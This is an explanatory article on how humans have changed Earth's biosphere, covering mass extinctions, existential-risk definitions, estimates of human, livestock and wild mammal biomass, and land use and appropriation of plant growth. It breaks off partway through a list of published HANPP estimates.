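# Human impact on Earth's biosphere and the risk of a human-caused mass extinction

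## What do "biosphere", "mass extinction" and "existential risk" mean here?

The biosphere is everything alive on Earth, from forests and whales to bacteria in rock far below the ground, together with the soil, water and air around them. People have changed it by hunting and fishing, by clearing land for crops and livestock, by moving species and diseases between continents and, more recently, by warming the climate. Many biologists think that these pressures could end in a mass extinction. Palaeontologists usually recognise only five mass extinctions in the past 540 million years or so. Existential risk, the subject of a separate body of work, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have become. The two subjects overlap where damage to the biosphere might grow large enough to threaten people.

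Ecologists often measure the biosphere by the mass of living matter, palaeontologists measure mass extinctions by counting the kinds of animal that disappear from the fossil record, and writers on existential risk care mainly about the future of humanity. A change that is huge by one of these measures can be slight by another.

### Biomass and plant growth

Biomass is the total weight of the living things in a group or place, and measuring it can give very different results from counting species. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the biomass of all life from hundreds of earlier studies. Insects, with about a million described species, make up a tiny share of the total, while a single species, the Antarctic krill, far outweighs all the world's birds.

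Researchers measure biomass as live weight, which includes water, or as the weight of the carbon in organisms. Bar-On and colleagues used carbon because it does not depend on water content, so they could add together organisms as different as jellyfish and oaks. They estimate that all life contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, including about 450 billion in plants, 70 billion in bacteria and only 2 billion in animals. The bacterial figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

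About 70% of an animal's live weight is water, and carbon makes up about half of the rest, according to *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*. Carbon is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of live weight. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) rounds this to one sixth when converting live weight to carbon.

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals contained about 0.02 billion tonnes (20 million tonnes) of carbon before the great losses of the last ice age. Multiplying by six converts this to 120 million tonnes of live weight, the figure Our World in Data gives for land mammals around 100,000 years ago. The match doesn't independently confirm either figure, because both come from one estimate by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky in *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future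 Extinctions* (2008). Comparing a carbon figure for one date with a live-weight figure for another introduces a sixfold error.

Biomass is the amount of living matter present at a given time. Net primary production (NPP) is the plant matter that photosynthesis adds each year, minus what the plants burn in their own respiration. Algae and photosynthetic bacteria count as plants here. The sea's photosynthetic life holds only about 1 billion tonnes of carbon, against some 450 billion in land plants, yet land and sea have roughly equal NPP because the tiny organisms responsible for most production at sea replace themselves within days. NPP matters for animals because nearly all of their food comes from it, directly or through other animals. Barnosky argues from this that when one large species takes a growing share of NPP, less remains for the others.

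### Extinction rates

Species also die out when nothing unusual is happening. About 99% of the roughly four billion species that have ever evolved are gone, according to *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues, 2011). To tell a crisis from this ordinary turnover, researchers need a rate that accounts for how many species they were watching and for how long. The usual unit is extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), where a species-year is one species existing for one year.

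Ten thousand species followed for 100 years make up a million species-years. If two of them die out in that century, the rate is 2 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* treats a mammal rate of 1.8 E/MSY as a 1.8 in a million chance that a given species will die out in a given year. At that rate, an average species would last about 550,000 years.

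The background rate is the extinction rate in ordinary geological times, between mass extinctions. No single figure fits all of life:

- For mammals, Barnosky and colleagues calculate about 1.8 E/MSY from fossils, by a method that they chose to err on the high side. An earlier calculation, which they also report, gives 0.4.
- For marine invertebrates, *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives a range of 0.1 to 1.
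- For plants, *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives 0.05 to 0.35.

*Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of 2 E/MSY for vertebrates. A statement that a group is dying out at "a hundred times the background rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which background rate it uses. For mammals alone, using 0.4 instead of 1.8 E/MSY makes the multiple more than four times as large.

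Modern and fossil extinction rates are also hard to compare because fossil rates are averages over a million years or more, while modern records cover a few centuries. Extinctions come in bursts, so a rate measured over a short period depends heavily on whether the period includes one. There are roughly 5,500 mammal species, so one extinction in a year gives a rate of about 180 E/MSY, and a year without any gives zero. Barnosky and colleagues found that in the mammal data, the most common rate over spans of less than a thousand years was zero, but the highest rates rose as the spans got shorter. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* notes that some researchers prefer to judge a mass extinction by the share of species lost rather than by rates. Rates can be compared more fairly than that preference implies, but a simple ratio of a modern rate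 to a fossil one is suspect if it doesn't adjust for the different time spans.

### The five mass extinctions

A mass extinction is usually defined as the loss of about three quarters or more of species in a geologically short time, typically less than two million years according to Barnosky and colleagues. The time limit is essential because ordinary turnover can remove as large a share of species over a longer period without being a catastrophe, since new species arise in the meantime. In *Forty years later* (2023), the palaeontologist Charles Marshall estimates that ordinary turnover would remove about 90% of a set of marine species in 7.4 million years.

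The shares of species and the causes below follow Barnosky and colleagues, except for the lower end-Permian figure of 81%, which comes from a later recalculation that Marshall reports. Geologists have since moved the end-Permian date from 251 to about 252 million years ago and the end-Cretaceous date from 65 to 66 million, the figure in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?*

| Event | Million years ago | Species lost | Leading explanation |
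|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 443 | about 86% | Onset of ice ages, with repeated changes of sea level |
| Late Devonian | 359 | about 75% | Cooling and oxygen-poor seas, possibly from the spread of land plants |
| End-Permian | 252 | 81–96% | Volcanism in Siberia |
| End-Triassic | 200 | about 80% | Volcanism in the Central Atlantic region, which raised carbon dioxide |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | about 76% | Asteroid impact in Yucatán |

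The last column mixes two sorts of cause. In a review completed in 2023, Thomas Algeo of the University of Cincinnati separates the trigger of a mass extinction from the resulting changes in climate and environment that kill species. He finds strong cases for three kinds of trigger among the five mass extinctions: impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and evolutionary events. The spread of land plants may be an example of the third kind. If they helped cause the Devonian losses by drawing down carbon dioxide and altering soils, then a new form of life has changed the planet enough to help cause a mass extinction before.

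The 75% threshold is a convention, and Marshall shows how it came about. In 1982, David Raup and Jack Sepkoski used a tally of marine animal families to identify five periods when losses clearly exceeded the general trend. The threshold was added later to describe those five events. It also depends on estimates of species losses, not direct counts. Palaeontologists mostly count genera, the groups one level above species, because fossils often preserve too little of an animal to tell close relatives apart. They then estimate species losses from the genera that disappear. The familiar 96% for the end-Permian is the upper limit of one such estimate. Steven Stanley's 2016 recalculation lowered it to 81%, and if Stanley is right, none of the other four events reaches 75%.

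The number five has no special significance either. Raup and Sepkoski assumed that extinction rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Within a year, James Quinn pointed out that a lopsided, lognormal curve fits the data much better, and on that curve none of the five stands apart from the rest. Extinctions form a continuum from small to large. Several intervals in the Cambrian, before the first event in the table, even show proportionally higher extinction rates, although new groups appeared so fast that diversity did not fall. The five are still the largest events since the early Ordovician, including in studies that correct for gaps in the fossil record.

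The high threshold is useful because it keeps people from calling every wave of extinctions a mass extinction, but an event that wiped out 70% of species would be nearly as great a disaster. Marshall prefers Sepkoski's looser 1986 definition, which has no percentage: a substantial rise in extinction, over a relatively short time, in more than one widespread major group, that lowers diversity at least temporarily.

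### Four outcomes that people confuse

Discussions of ecological collapse often fail to distinguish between the loss of many species, a mass extinction, the extinction of humanity and the end of all life. By definition, a mass extinction is a loss of many species, and the end of all life would include the other three. Any other claim that one of these leads to another needs its own argument.

Many species can die out without a mass extinction. By Barnosky's count, at least 178 species of large mammals died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, roughly half of all those weighing more than 44 kilograms. Writers sometimes call this a mass extinction. Lister (2011) argues in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* that it does not compare with the great events of the distant past, which struck many groups of animals and plants on land and at sea, while this one struck large mammals. The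 large-mammal extinctions fail Sepkoski's looser test for the same reason.

Humans could survive a mass extinction that killed three quarters of species, but it is not obvious in advance whether they would. In normal times, species with small ranges and low numbers are most at risk, so humans would be very safe. However, Barnosky and colleagues observe that mass extinctions also kill off widespread and abundant species, and that large-bodied animals can suffer especially badly. Humans count as large-bodied by the 44-kilogram threshold, but they can store grain and build greenhouses, which no species lost in past mass extinctions could do.

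An existential catastrophe for humanity need not be a mass extinction. A disease that killed every human would remove one species out of millions, and it might ease the pressure on many of the others.

The end of all life is a much more remote prospect than the other three because of microbes. Mass-extinction percentages are based on animals with shells, bones and other hard parts, so they don't measure how bacteria fared. According to Bar-On and colleagues, about 90% of bacterial biomass lies deep underground, mostly in water-bearing rock and below the seafloor, where cells may take thousands of years to replace themselves. Darkness, fire or a poisoned atmosphere could devastate life at the surface but hardly affect these cells. Sterilising the Earth would require making the rock itself uninhabitable, on land and under every ocean, which none of the five events in the table came close to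 doing.

### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable misfortune, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. He defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal, where the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

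Toby Ord, who credits Bostrom with the term, gives a shorter definition in his book *The Precipice*: an existential risk is one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). According to *What is existential security*, this destruction could be extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, or a dystopia from which they never escape.

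The two definitions agree on most cases, and under both, permanence matters more than the number of deaths. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too early. Bostrom's wording adds a complication, because if humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, humanity would have ended but intelligent life from Earth would not.

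Neither definition mentions other species, so a mass extinction would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone or left the survivors permanently unable to recover. Bostrom lists threats to biodiversity among the endurable risks, though he adds that an endurable risk can still be very serious. He leaves biodiversity loss off his list of ways intelligent life might suddenly end because it seemed to him too unlikely to cause that, a judgement he states briefly without arguing for it in detail. Ord writes that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals. On either view, the loss of most of the world's species could be among the worst things people ever did without being an existential catastrophe.

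## How much of the weight of land animals is now human or farmed?

People and their domesticated animals make up about 98% of the weight of all land mammals. Ten thousand years ago, their share was almost certainly below 1%. The best-known version of this comparison comes from Paul MacCready, an American aircraft designer.

### MacCready's estimate

In *Nature vs. humans*, a TED talk, MacCready (1998) compared the weight of people, livestock and pets with that of all wild vertebrates on land and in the air. He put the human portion at less than a tenth of one percent 10,000 years ago, and said that humans, livestock and pets now made up 97% of the total. Five years later, in *A flight on solar wings*, he raised the figure to 98%. He repeated it in a letter to the website Edge, written when the world had 6.2 billion people, and attributed the remaining 2% to "all natural creatures".

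He did not explain his method in either talk or in the letter. Fat Knowledge's blog post *Humans in Charge of 98% of Terrestrial Vertebrates* (2006) describes a failed attempt to work out how he got the number.

His 1998 claim that the share had jumped from 25% to 97% in the previous 25 years is certainly wrong. The world had about 3.9 billion people in 1973, who weighed roughly 195 million tonnes at 50 kg each. Even if people had made up the whole 25%, with no livestock, the other animals would have had to weigh almost 600 million tonnes, about 30 times the modern estimate for wild land mammals.

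The philosopher Daniel Dennett brought the figure to a much larger audience. In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), he wrote that humans and their domesticated animals had gone from "less than 1 percent" of land vertebrate biomass to "over 98 percent". He used this as evidence that domestication had benefited both humans and the animals, in the evolutionary sense that both had multiplied. In a TED talk, he credited the calculation to MacCready. By his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he was using MacCready's original 0.1% and called the change the "MacCready Explosion". According to the reading notes in Book Summaries, he ranked it with the origin of complex cells and the Cambrian explosion as one of three pivotal transitions in the history of life.

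### Redoing the calculation

The share is the weight of people and their animals divided by the combined weight of people, their animals and wild animals. Weights from here on are live weights unless marked as carbon. A share among mammals is the same in either measure, because the same conversion applies to every mammal species and cancels out.

Humans made up an estimated 0.2% of the weight of land mammals 10,000 years ago. Assuming 50 kg each, the average Barnosky uses for Stone Age people, 4 million people weighed 0.2 million tonnes. Our World in Data estimates that wild land mammals weighed 90 million tonnes at that time, so the human share was 0.2 ÷ 90.2.

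The most recent estimate of the total weight of people and domesticated mammals is about 1,100 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes. People and domesticated mammals therefore make up about 98% of the weight of land mammals (1,100 ÷ 1,120).

MacCready's present-day figure therefore holds up, at least for mammals, but his figure for the past is about half of what these inputs give. The table shows how the results change with different inputs. Its highest figure for ancient wildlife, 700 million tonnes, comes from *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (Manzano, Pardo and colleagues, 2023).

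| Inputs | Share of people and their animals |
|---|---|
| **10,000 years ago** | |
| 4 million people, 90 million tonnes of wild land mammals | 0.2% |
| 2.4 million people instead of 4 million | 0.1% |
| 5 million people, 60 million tonnes of wild land mammals | 0.4% |
| 4 million people, with as much livestock per person as today | 0.6% |
| 4 million people, 700 million tonnes of wild land mammals | 0.03% |
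| **Today** | |
| 1,100 million tonnes of people and domesticated mammals, 20 million wild | 98.2% |
| 13 million tonnes of wild land mammals (low end of the range) | 98.8% |
| 38 million tonnes of wild land mammals (high end of the range) | 96.7% |
| Adding 30 million tonnes of poultry and 11 million of wild birds | 97.3% |
| Adding 40 million tonnes of whales, seals and other sea mammals | 94.8% |

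Estimates of the past share can vary by a factor of 20, while estimates of the present share vary by only a few percentage points. Doubling the number of people doubles their share when they are a tiny part of the total, but even large errors barely change the share when people and their animals are nearly all of it. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, gives a total of 1,850 million tonnes for vertebrates in 2015, with 76% of it, about 1,400 million tonnes, in domesticated animals. That is more than double the 630 million tonnes that Greenspoon and colleagues give for livestock, yet the review's share for people and their animals is still 99%.

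MacCready's comparison also covered birds, reptiles and amphibians. The total weight of wild birds is hard to estimate. Bar-On and colleagues got 5 million tonnes by one method and 24 million by another, and used the geometric mean, about 11 million. Even the higher figure lowers the human and farmed share by only about two percentage points. The mammal censuses leave out reptiles and amphibians, but these would have to weigh about 95 million tonnes, nearly five times as much as all wild land mammals, to bring the share down to 90%.

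His "under 0.1%" for the past is less certain. With 4 million people and no livestock, wild animals would have had to weigh more than 200 million tonnes in total for it to be true. Dennett's looser "less than 1 percent" holds for almost any reasonable choice of inputs.

### How researchers weigh the world's mammals

Each of these totals is a number of animals multiplied by an average weight. The totals differ mainly in how researchers estimate the number of animals.

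Greenspoon and colleagues estimate the total weight of people by multiplying the United Nations' figure of 7.95 billion people in 2021 by 50 kg, an average that includes children. For livestock, they use national counts collected by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and typical weights for each region. By these estimates, cattle make up about 38% of the weight of all mammals, slightly more than people at 36%. IEEE Spectrum's *Planet of the Cows* also puts cattle ahead of people. The estimates for pets are less certain. The estimate for dogs, 20 million tonnes, is based on a count of nearly a billion animals, including strays, and equals the estimate for all wild land mammals.

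The estimate for wild mammals is the least certain part of the present-day total. Researchers have global population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species, so Greenspoon and colleagues trained a statistical model on those species and used it to estimate the rest. The counted species include the heavy and abundant ones, such as white-tailed deer, wild boar and African elephants, which make up most of the weight, so errors in the model affect only the smaller part of the estimate. The 95% range for wild land mammals still runs from 13 to 38 million tonnes.

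The 2018 census by Bar-On and colleagues reached nearly the same share with older data. *Statistics to open your eyes* (2019) quotes its figures in tonnes of carbon: 0.06 billion for people, 0.1 billion for livestock, and 0.007 billion for wild mammals on land and at sea. People and livestock therefore make up 96% of all mammal biomass, compared with 95% in the later census. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because Yinon Bar-On and Ron Milo worked on both studies. Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel also produced the 2025 estimates for the period since 1850.

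Nobody counted mammoths, so Barnosky had to infer their numbers from body size. Large animals live at lower densities than small ones, and studies of living species show roughly how the two are related. For large plant-eaters Barnosky uses

log₁₀(animals per km²) = 1.01 − 0.44 × log₁₀(body weight in kg).

One-tonne plant-eaters should then number about 0.5 per square kilometre. Barnosky assumed that each large species in Australia occupied 7.8% of the continent, or about 600,000 km². That gives about 290,000 animals, weighing about 0.3 million tonnes in total. Barnosky did this for every large mammal species on five continents and added up the results.

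The method assumes that every species on a continent is equally widespread, which is never true of real animals. Barnosky claims only that it is accurate to within an order of magnitude. He shows the totals only in charts, which may be why later researchers quote different numbers from the same work. For the period before the large Ice Age mammals died out, Our World in Data gives 120 million tonnes, while Manzano and colleagues give about 200 million.

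Some popular series combine several of these studies. Our World in Data's *Wild mammals have declined by 85% since the rise of humans* (2021) uses Barnosky for the distant past, the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil's *Harvesting the Biosphere* for 1900, and Bar-On and colleagues for 2015. It shows the biomass of wild land mammals falling from 20 million to 3 million tonnes of carbon. Each estimate was made with a different method, so some of the drop between them could come from the change in method. The 85% decline also spans 100,000 years, and much of it happened before farming began.

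### Was the Ice Age world much fuller of animals?

Manzano and colleagues think Barnosky's figure is several times too low. They base their estimate on the weight of plant-eaters that grazing land can support. Large, well-connected African parks often hold around 10 tonnes per square kilometre. They find similar densities in a careful livestock survey of Spain in 1750 (10.7 tonnes) and in estimates for the bison of the North American plains before 1800 (10.3 tonnes). They apply 10 tonnes to 62 million km² of land that animals and fire could have kept open, including the northern steppe where mammoths lived, and 1 tonne to another 71 million km² of drier or more forested land. Their total is about 700 million tonnes, including about 300 million on the northern steppe.

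Their density is probably somewhat high. They report averages of 6.8 to 7.8 tonnes for the more productive protected areas in Africa, though they argue that fences and farms around the parks keep these averages down. With those averages, the same calculation gives roughly 500 to 550 million tonnes. The calculation also estimates the weight of animals the land could have fed, which may not be what lived there once people had begun hunting. But even the reduced figure is at least twice Barnosky's, and other evidence also suggests a higher total. Smith and colleagues (2016) compared ancient animal numbers with the methane trapped in ice cores, since grazing animals belch methane, and their data add up to about 800 million tonnes.

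Genetic evidence gives a figure in between. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 living species of large animals to reconstruct their past population sizes. Numbers had fallen in 91% of the species, and the researchers estimate that the total biomass of large animals dropped by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years. If today's 20 million tonnes is what remains after a drop of that size, the starting total would have been 250 to 400 million tonnes. This conversion is rough, partly because the 20 million includes small mammals.

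Barnosky's figure for the past is therefore probably too low, though it is unclear by how much. A higher figure would make MacCready's "under 0.1%" more likely to be right. It would also mean that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by far more than the usually cited 85%. A fall from 700 to 20 million tonnes is a loss of 97%.

### The change since 1850

Records are much better for the past two centuries. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Greenspoon and others, estimates that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and domesticated mammals together. The combined weight of people and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

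The Weizmann Institute of Science's press release *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) adds that people increased by roughly 700% and domesticated animals by 400%. Taken literally, those increases imply about 50 million tonnes of people and 140 million tonnes of domesticated animals in 1850, a total close to the published 200 million.

| Live weight, million tonnes | 1850s | Today |
|---|---|---|
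| People | about 50 (implied) | about 390 |
| Domesticated mammals | about 140 (implied) | about 700 |
| Wild land mammals | 50–70 | about 20 |
| Wild sea mammals | about 130 | about 40 |

Accounts differ on how much wild mammals have declined. In the paper's abstract, the researchers write that the total weight of wild mammals "decreased by more than 2-fold", and they give a 70% decline only for sea mammals. The press release gives 70% for all wild mammals, from 200 to 60 million tonnes, while Nature Asia's summary gives "more than half". These statements are compatible, but "more than half" is the weaker claim and suits the data better, because the 1850 figures rest on limited records and the 95% range for today's sea mammals alone is 20 to 80 million tonnes.

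Estimates of the total weight of wild land mammals in 1850 also differ. The press release's totals imply 70 million tonnes, while Our World in Data gives 50 million for the same study. The total has therefore fallen by between 60% and 71% since then. According to the press release, African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do now.

At sea, most of the damage came from industrial whaling in the mid-20th century. Marine mammals have recovered a little in recent decades, after the ban on commercial hunting of the great whales. Only about 2% of marine mammal species have gone extinct since the 1850s, so counting extinctions would miss nearly all of this loss.

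By 1850, people and domesticated mammals already made up 74% to 80% of the weight of land mammals. Most of the rise in their share from near zero to 98% had therefore happened before the oil age, when the world had little more than a billion people. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports a starker change, with wild mammals falling from about half of all mammal weight to 5%, but that comparison includes whales.

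### Wild losses and human growth

The share of people and livestock rose mainly because they multiplied, although wild mammals also declined. By the figures above, people and their livestock grew from 0.2 to 1,100 million tonnes over 10,000 years, an increase of about 5,500 times. Wild land mammals fell from 90 to 20 million tonnes, a factor of 4.5. If wild mammals had stayed at 90 million tonnes, people and livestock would still make up 92% of the total today. If wild mammals had fallen to 20 million tonnes but people and livestock had stayed at 0.2 million, their share would be only 1%.

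Since 1850, growth in the weight of humans and livestock has also raised their share of land mammal weight more than wild losses have, though by a smaller margin. If wild land mammals still weighed as much in total as they did in 1850, the human and farmed share today would be 94–96%.

The total weight of land mammals rose from about 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago to 250 million in 1850 and more than 1,100 million now, so livestock did more than replace wild herds. Our World in Data attributes the increase to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, better crops and cleared land, which together produce far more food for people and livestock than the same land produced before. Bar-On and colleagues find only a fourfold rise in the weight of all mammals, because their starting total includes whales before whaling. If Manzano and colleagues are right that wild land animals once weighed 700 million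 tonnes, the total on land has grown by only about 60%, and livestock largely did replace wild herds. If those herds had all survived, today's people and livestock would make up 61% of the total.

Barnosky's account of the same history puts more emphasis on competition between people and other large mammals for plant growth. He estimates that human population growth made up for the weight of the large mammals lost in Australia and in the first wave of losses in northern Eurasia. Between 15,500 and 11,500 years ago, many more species died out and total biomass crashed, because there were still too few people to make up the difference. Biomass took about 9,700 years to return to its old level, close to the start of the Industrial Revolution, and almost all of the recovery came from people and livestock. Barnosky infers that sunlight had limited the total weight of large animals, and that people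 exceeded this limit only by burning fossil fuels.

The late recovery fits the newer numbers reasonably well, since people and their animals weighed about 200 million tonnes by the 1850s. The early balance is harder to believe. Four million people weighed 0.2 million tonnes, less than the one-tonne Australian species in the example above weighed alone. Unless the population series Barnosky used is far higher than other estimates, human growth could not have matched those losses. He also writes that large-animal biomass is now "orders of magnitude" above its old level, but as Manzano and colleagues tabulate his figures, it rose from about 200 to 950 million tonnes, which is less than fivefold.

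People can affect wildlife far more than their combined weight suggests. A few million hunters helped wipe out many of the largest land mammals, though together they weighed almost nothing by comparison. They killed animals and perhaps burned vegetation, but there were too few of them for competition for food to have played more than a small part.

### What the share leaves out

Land vertebrates are a very small part of life. People contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon out of 550 billion in all living things, or about 0.01%. *Humans are a massive minority on Earth* (World Economic Forum, 2018) reports an estimate by the 2018 census researchers that all animals make up about 0.5%. Insects and their relatives contain about 1 billion tonnes of carbon and fish 0.7 billion, so people and livestock together make up about 8% of animal biomass. A figure of 98% for their share of all animals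 would be about 12 times too high.

The largest human effect on biomass has been the loss of plants. The same researchers estimate that the mass of life on Earth has halved since humans appeared. Because most of that mass is in plants, the loss runs to hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon. Wild land mammals have lost about 0.02 billion tonnes, on the usual figures. The human and farmed share of land-animal weight does not reflect the loss of forests, because it counts only animals.

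The share is also a poor measure of future change, because at 98% it has almost no room to rise. If half of the remaining wild land mammals vanished, it would rise from 98.2% to 99.1%. Doubling the number of people and livestock would raise it by the same amount. A conservation programme that doubled the weight of wild land mammals would lower it only to 96.5%.

The weight of wild land mammals per person does not flatten out in this way. The inputs above give about 22 tonnes per person 10,000 years ago. Do the Math's *Ecological Cliff Edge* puts the figure at 80 kg in 1800 and 2.5 kg today, less than the weight of a typical pet cat. Population growth accounts for more of the drop since 1800 than wild losses do, since the number of people rose eightfold while the weight of wild land mammals fell to about a quarter.

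## How fast have other kinds of human impact grown?

Most measures of human impact grew very slowly for thousands of years, faster after 1800 and faster still after 1950. The share of animal weight has almost reached its limit, but energy use and the mass of human-made things are still rising steeply. Cropland, however, has expanded more slowly since 1950 than in the 150 years before.

The table compares growth by doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at its average growth rate. World population, for example, rose from 2.5 billion in 1950 to 8.3 billion in 2026. It grew by a factor of 3.32, or 1.73 doublings (log₂ 3.32), in 76 years, so it doubled every 44 years on average. HANPP, the human appropriation of net primary production, is the plant growth that people harvest or prevent by changing the land. An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules. A dash means there is no good estimate,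 and figures for other dates have the year in brackets.

| Measure | 10,000 years ago | 1800 | 1950 | Latest | Doubling time before 1800 | Doubling time 1800–1950 | Doubling time since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (billions) | 0.004 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 1,200 years | 113 years | 44 years |
| Cropland (million km²) | near 0 | 4 | 12 | 15.7 | – | 95 years | 180 years |
| HANPP (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | – | under 5.6 | 6.9 (1910) | 14.8 (2005) | – | – | 86 years (1910–2005) |
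| Energy use (exajoules a year) | 0.03 | 20 | 100 | 660 | 1,000 years | 65 years | 27 years |
| Human-made mass (billion tonnes, dry) | near 0 | – | 35 (1900) | 1,150 | – | – | 24 years (1900–2020) |

### Population

Many countries have held regular censuses only since the 19th or 20th century. Historians estimate earlier populations from tax rolls, household registers and parish records. No records exist from 10,000 years ago, so researchers estimate the population then by multiplying the area where people could live by the population densities of more recent hunter-gatherers.

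Population estimates for that time differ by a factor of two or more, but this hardly affects the average doubling time. Growing from 4 million people to 1 billion takes about eight doublings. Starting from 2 million adds a ninth, which shortens the average doubling time from about 1,200 years to 1,100.

Population growth peaked in the 1960s at more than 2% a year, fast enough to double the population in little over 30 years. It has since fallen below 1%. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, so it may never double again.

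### Land use

The most widely used reconstruction of past farmland is the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which Kees Klein Goldewijk and colleagues maintain. They use national statistics for recent decades. For earlier periods, they multiply the estimated population by an assumed area of farmland per person, then assign that farmland to places with suitable soil, slope and climate.

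By their figures, crops covered less than 1% of the world's land 2,000 years ago, about 2% in 1700 and 12% in 2015. The early figures, and therefore how sudden the growth looks, depend on how much land each person is assumed to have used. Farmers who cleared a new plot every few years and left the old one to regrow would have needed far more land than farmers who used the same fields every year. Jed Kaplan and colleagues assume that early farmers used more land per person, and their reconstruction has much more forest clearing before 1700.

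The ArchaeoGLOBE project used archaeologists' knowledge instead of population figures. For *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (2019), Lucas Stephens and colleagues asked 255 archaeologists how common foraging, herding and farming were in 146 regions at ten dates between 10,000 years ago and 1850. The answers imply that hunter-gatherers, farmers and herders had changed much of the planet by 3,000 years ago. For many regions, the archaeologists' dates for the spread of farming are earlier than those in HYDE.

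The ArchaeoGLOBE survey is good evidence that HYDE's farmland appears too late in many places. It can't replace HYDE, because the archaeologists chose among broad categories, such as "1–20% of the land", which can't be added up to a total area. They also know some regions much better than others.

Erle Ellis and colleagues looked further back in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (2021) and found that people already inhabited nearly three quarters of the Earth's land 12,000 years ago, including more than 95% of temperate woodland and 90% of tropical woodland. They conclude that the present loss of species usually comes from heavier use of land that earlier societies had already lived on, and seldom from people entering untouched wilderness.

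The three-quarters figure depends partly on HYDE, because Ellis and colleagues used its population maps. "Inhabited" also covers very light use. Four million people spread over three quarters of the land would have had about 25 km² each. They could still have changed a good deal of it by burning it and hunting large animals, but a map of where people lived doesn't show how much they changed the land.

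Together, these studies describe a long, slow spread of human impact followed by a steep rise, rather than one sudden change. People lived across most of the land before farming began, and farming and herding then spread over thousands of years. The steep rise came late and was largely an increase in how intensively people used land. Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, simulated vegetation for every year since 1600 and compared the changes in each place with estimated local limits. According to a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state* (2025), the simulation shows worrying changes in the middle latitudes as early as 1600. By 1900, 37% of the world's land was past its local limit, compared with 60% now.

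Forest loss has followed a similar course. Wong Hearing, Williams and colleagues report in *Humans could become the greatest driver of biosphere net gain* that about a third of the world's forest area has disappeared since the middle of the Holocene, the epoch that began 11,700 years ago. Half of that loss has happened since 1900.

*A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that cropland now covers 12% of land outside the ice sheets and built-up land about 1%. Grazing land, defined broadly to include open woodland, covers 36%, and managed forest covers 15%. The remaining 36% is wilderness, much of it too cold or dry for plants to grow well.

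### How much plant growth people take

Land area says little about how heavily people use land, since a wheat field and a lightly grazed steppe each count in full. HANPP measures intensity as well. Matej and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. They take a vegetation model's estimate of how much would grow in a place without any land use. This is the potential NPP.
2. They estimate how much actually grows there, using crop, livestock and timber statistics. The difference from the potential is the growth that land conversion has prevented or, where the difference is negative, added.
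3. They work out how much of the actual growth people and their livestock remove, including straw and losses during harvest.
4. They subtract this harvest from the actual growth to find what remains for other species. HANPP is the potential NPP minus this remainder.

The cropland of Africa and Asia shows why all four steps matter. The figures are for 2020, in millions of tonnes of carbon.

| | Africa | Asia |
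|---|---|---|
| Potential growth | 1,879 | 2,815 |
| Actual growth | 1,362 | 4,039 |
| Harvest | 835 | 3,009 |
| Left for other species | 527 | 1,030 |
| HANPP | 1,352 | 1,785 |
| HANPP as a share of potential | 72% | 63% |

Fertiliser, irrigation and multiple crops a year make Asian fields grow much more than wild vegetation would, so farmers there harvest more than that amount and still leave some growth behind. African farmers take less than half as much carbon per square kilometre, but their fields leave other species a smaller share of what wild vegetation would produce. High-yield farming therefore looks better by this measure, though Matej and colleagues note that the fertiliser, water and pesticides used to produce the extra growth also harm wildlife.

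Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) worldwide was an estimated 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020, or 19% of the potential production of 62.3 billion tonnes. The share is 36% in Europe and 13% in Russia and Central Asia.

Published estimates of the global share run from under 20% to 40%, mostly because researchers count different things:

- **About 40%.** In 1986, Peter Vitousek and colleagues counted everything that grew on farmland as taken, along with growth that people had prevented. On a narrower definition, they got 31%. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* quotes the study as 40%, while *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* quotes it as 33%.
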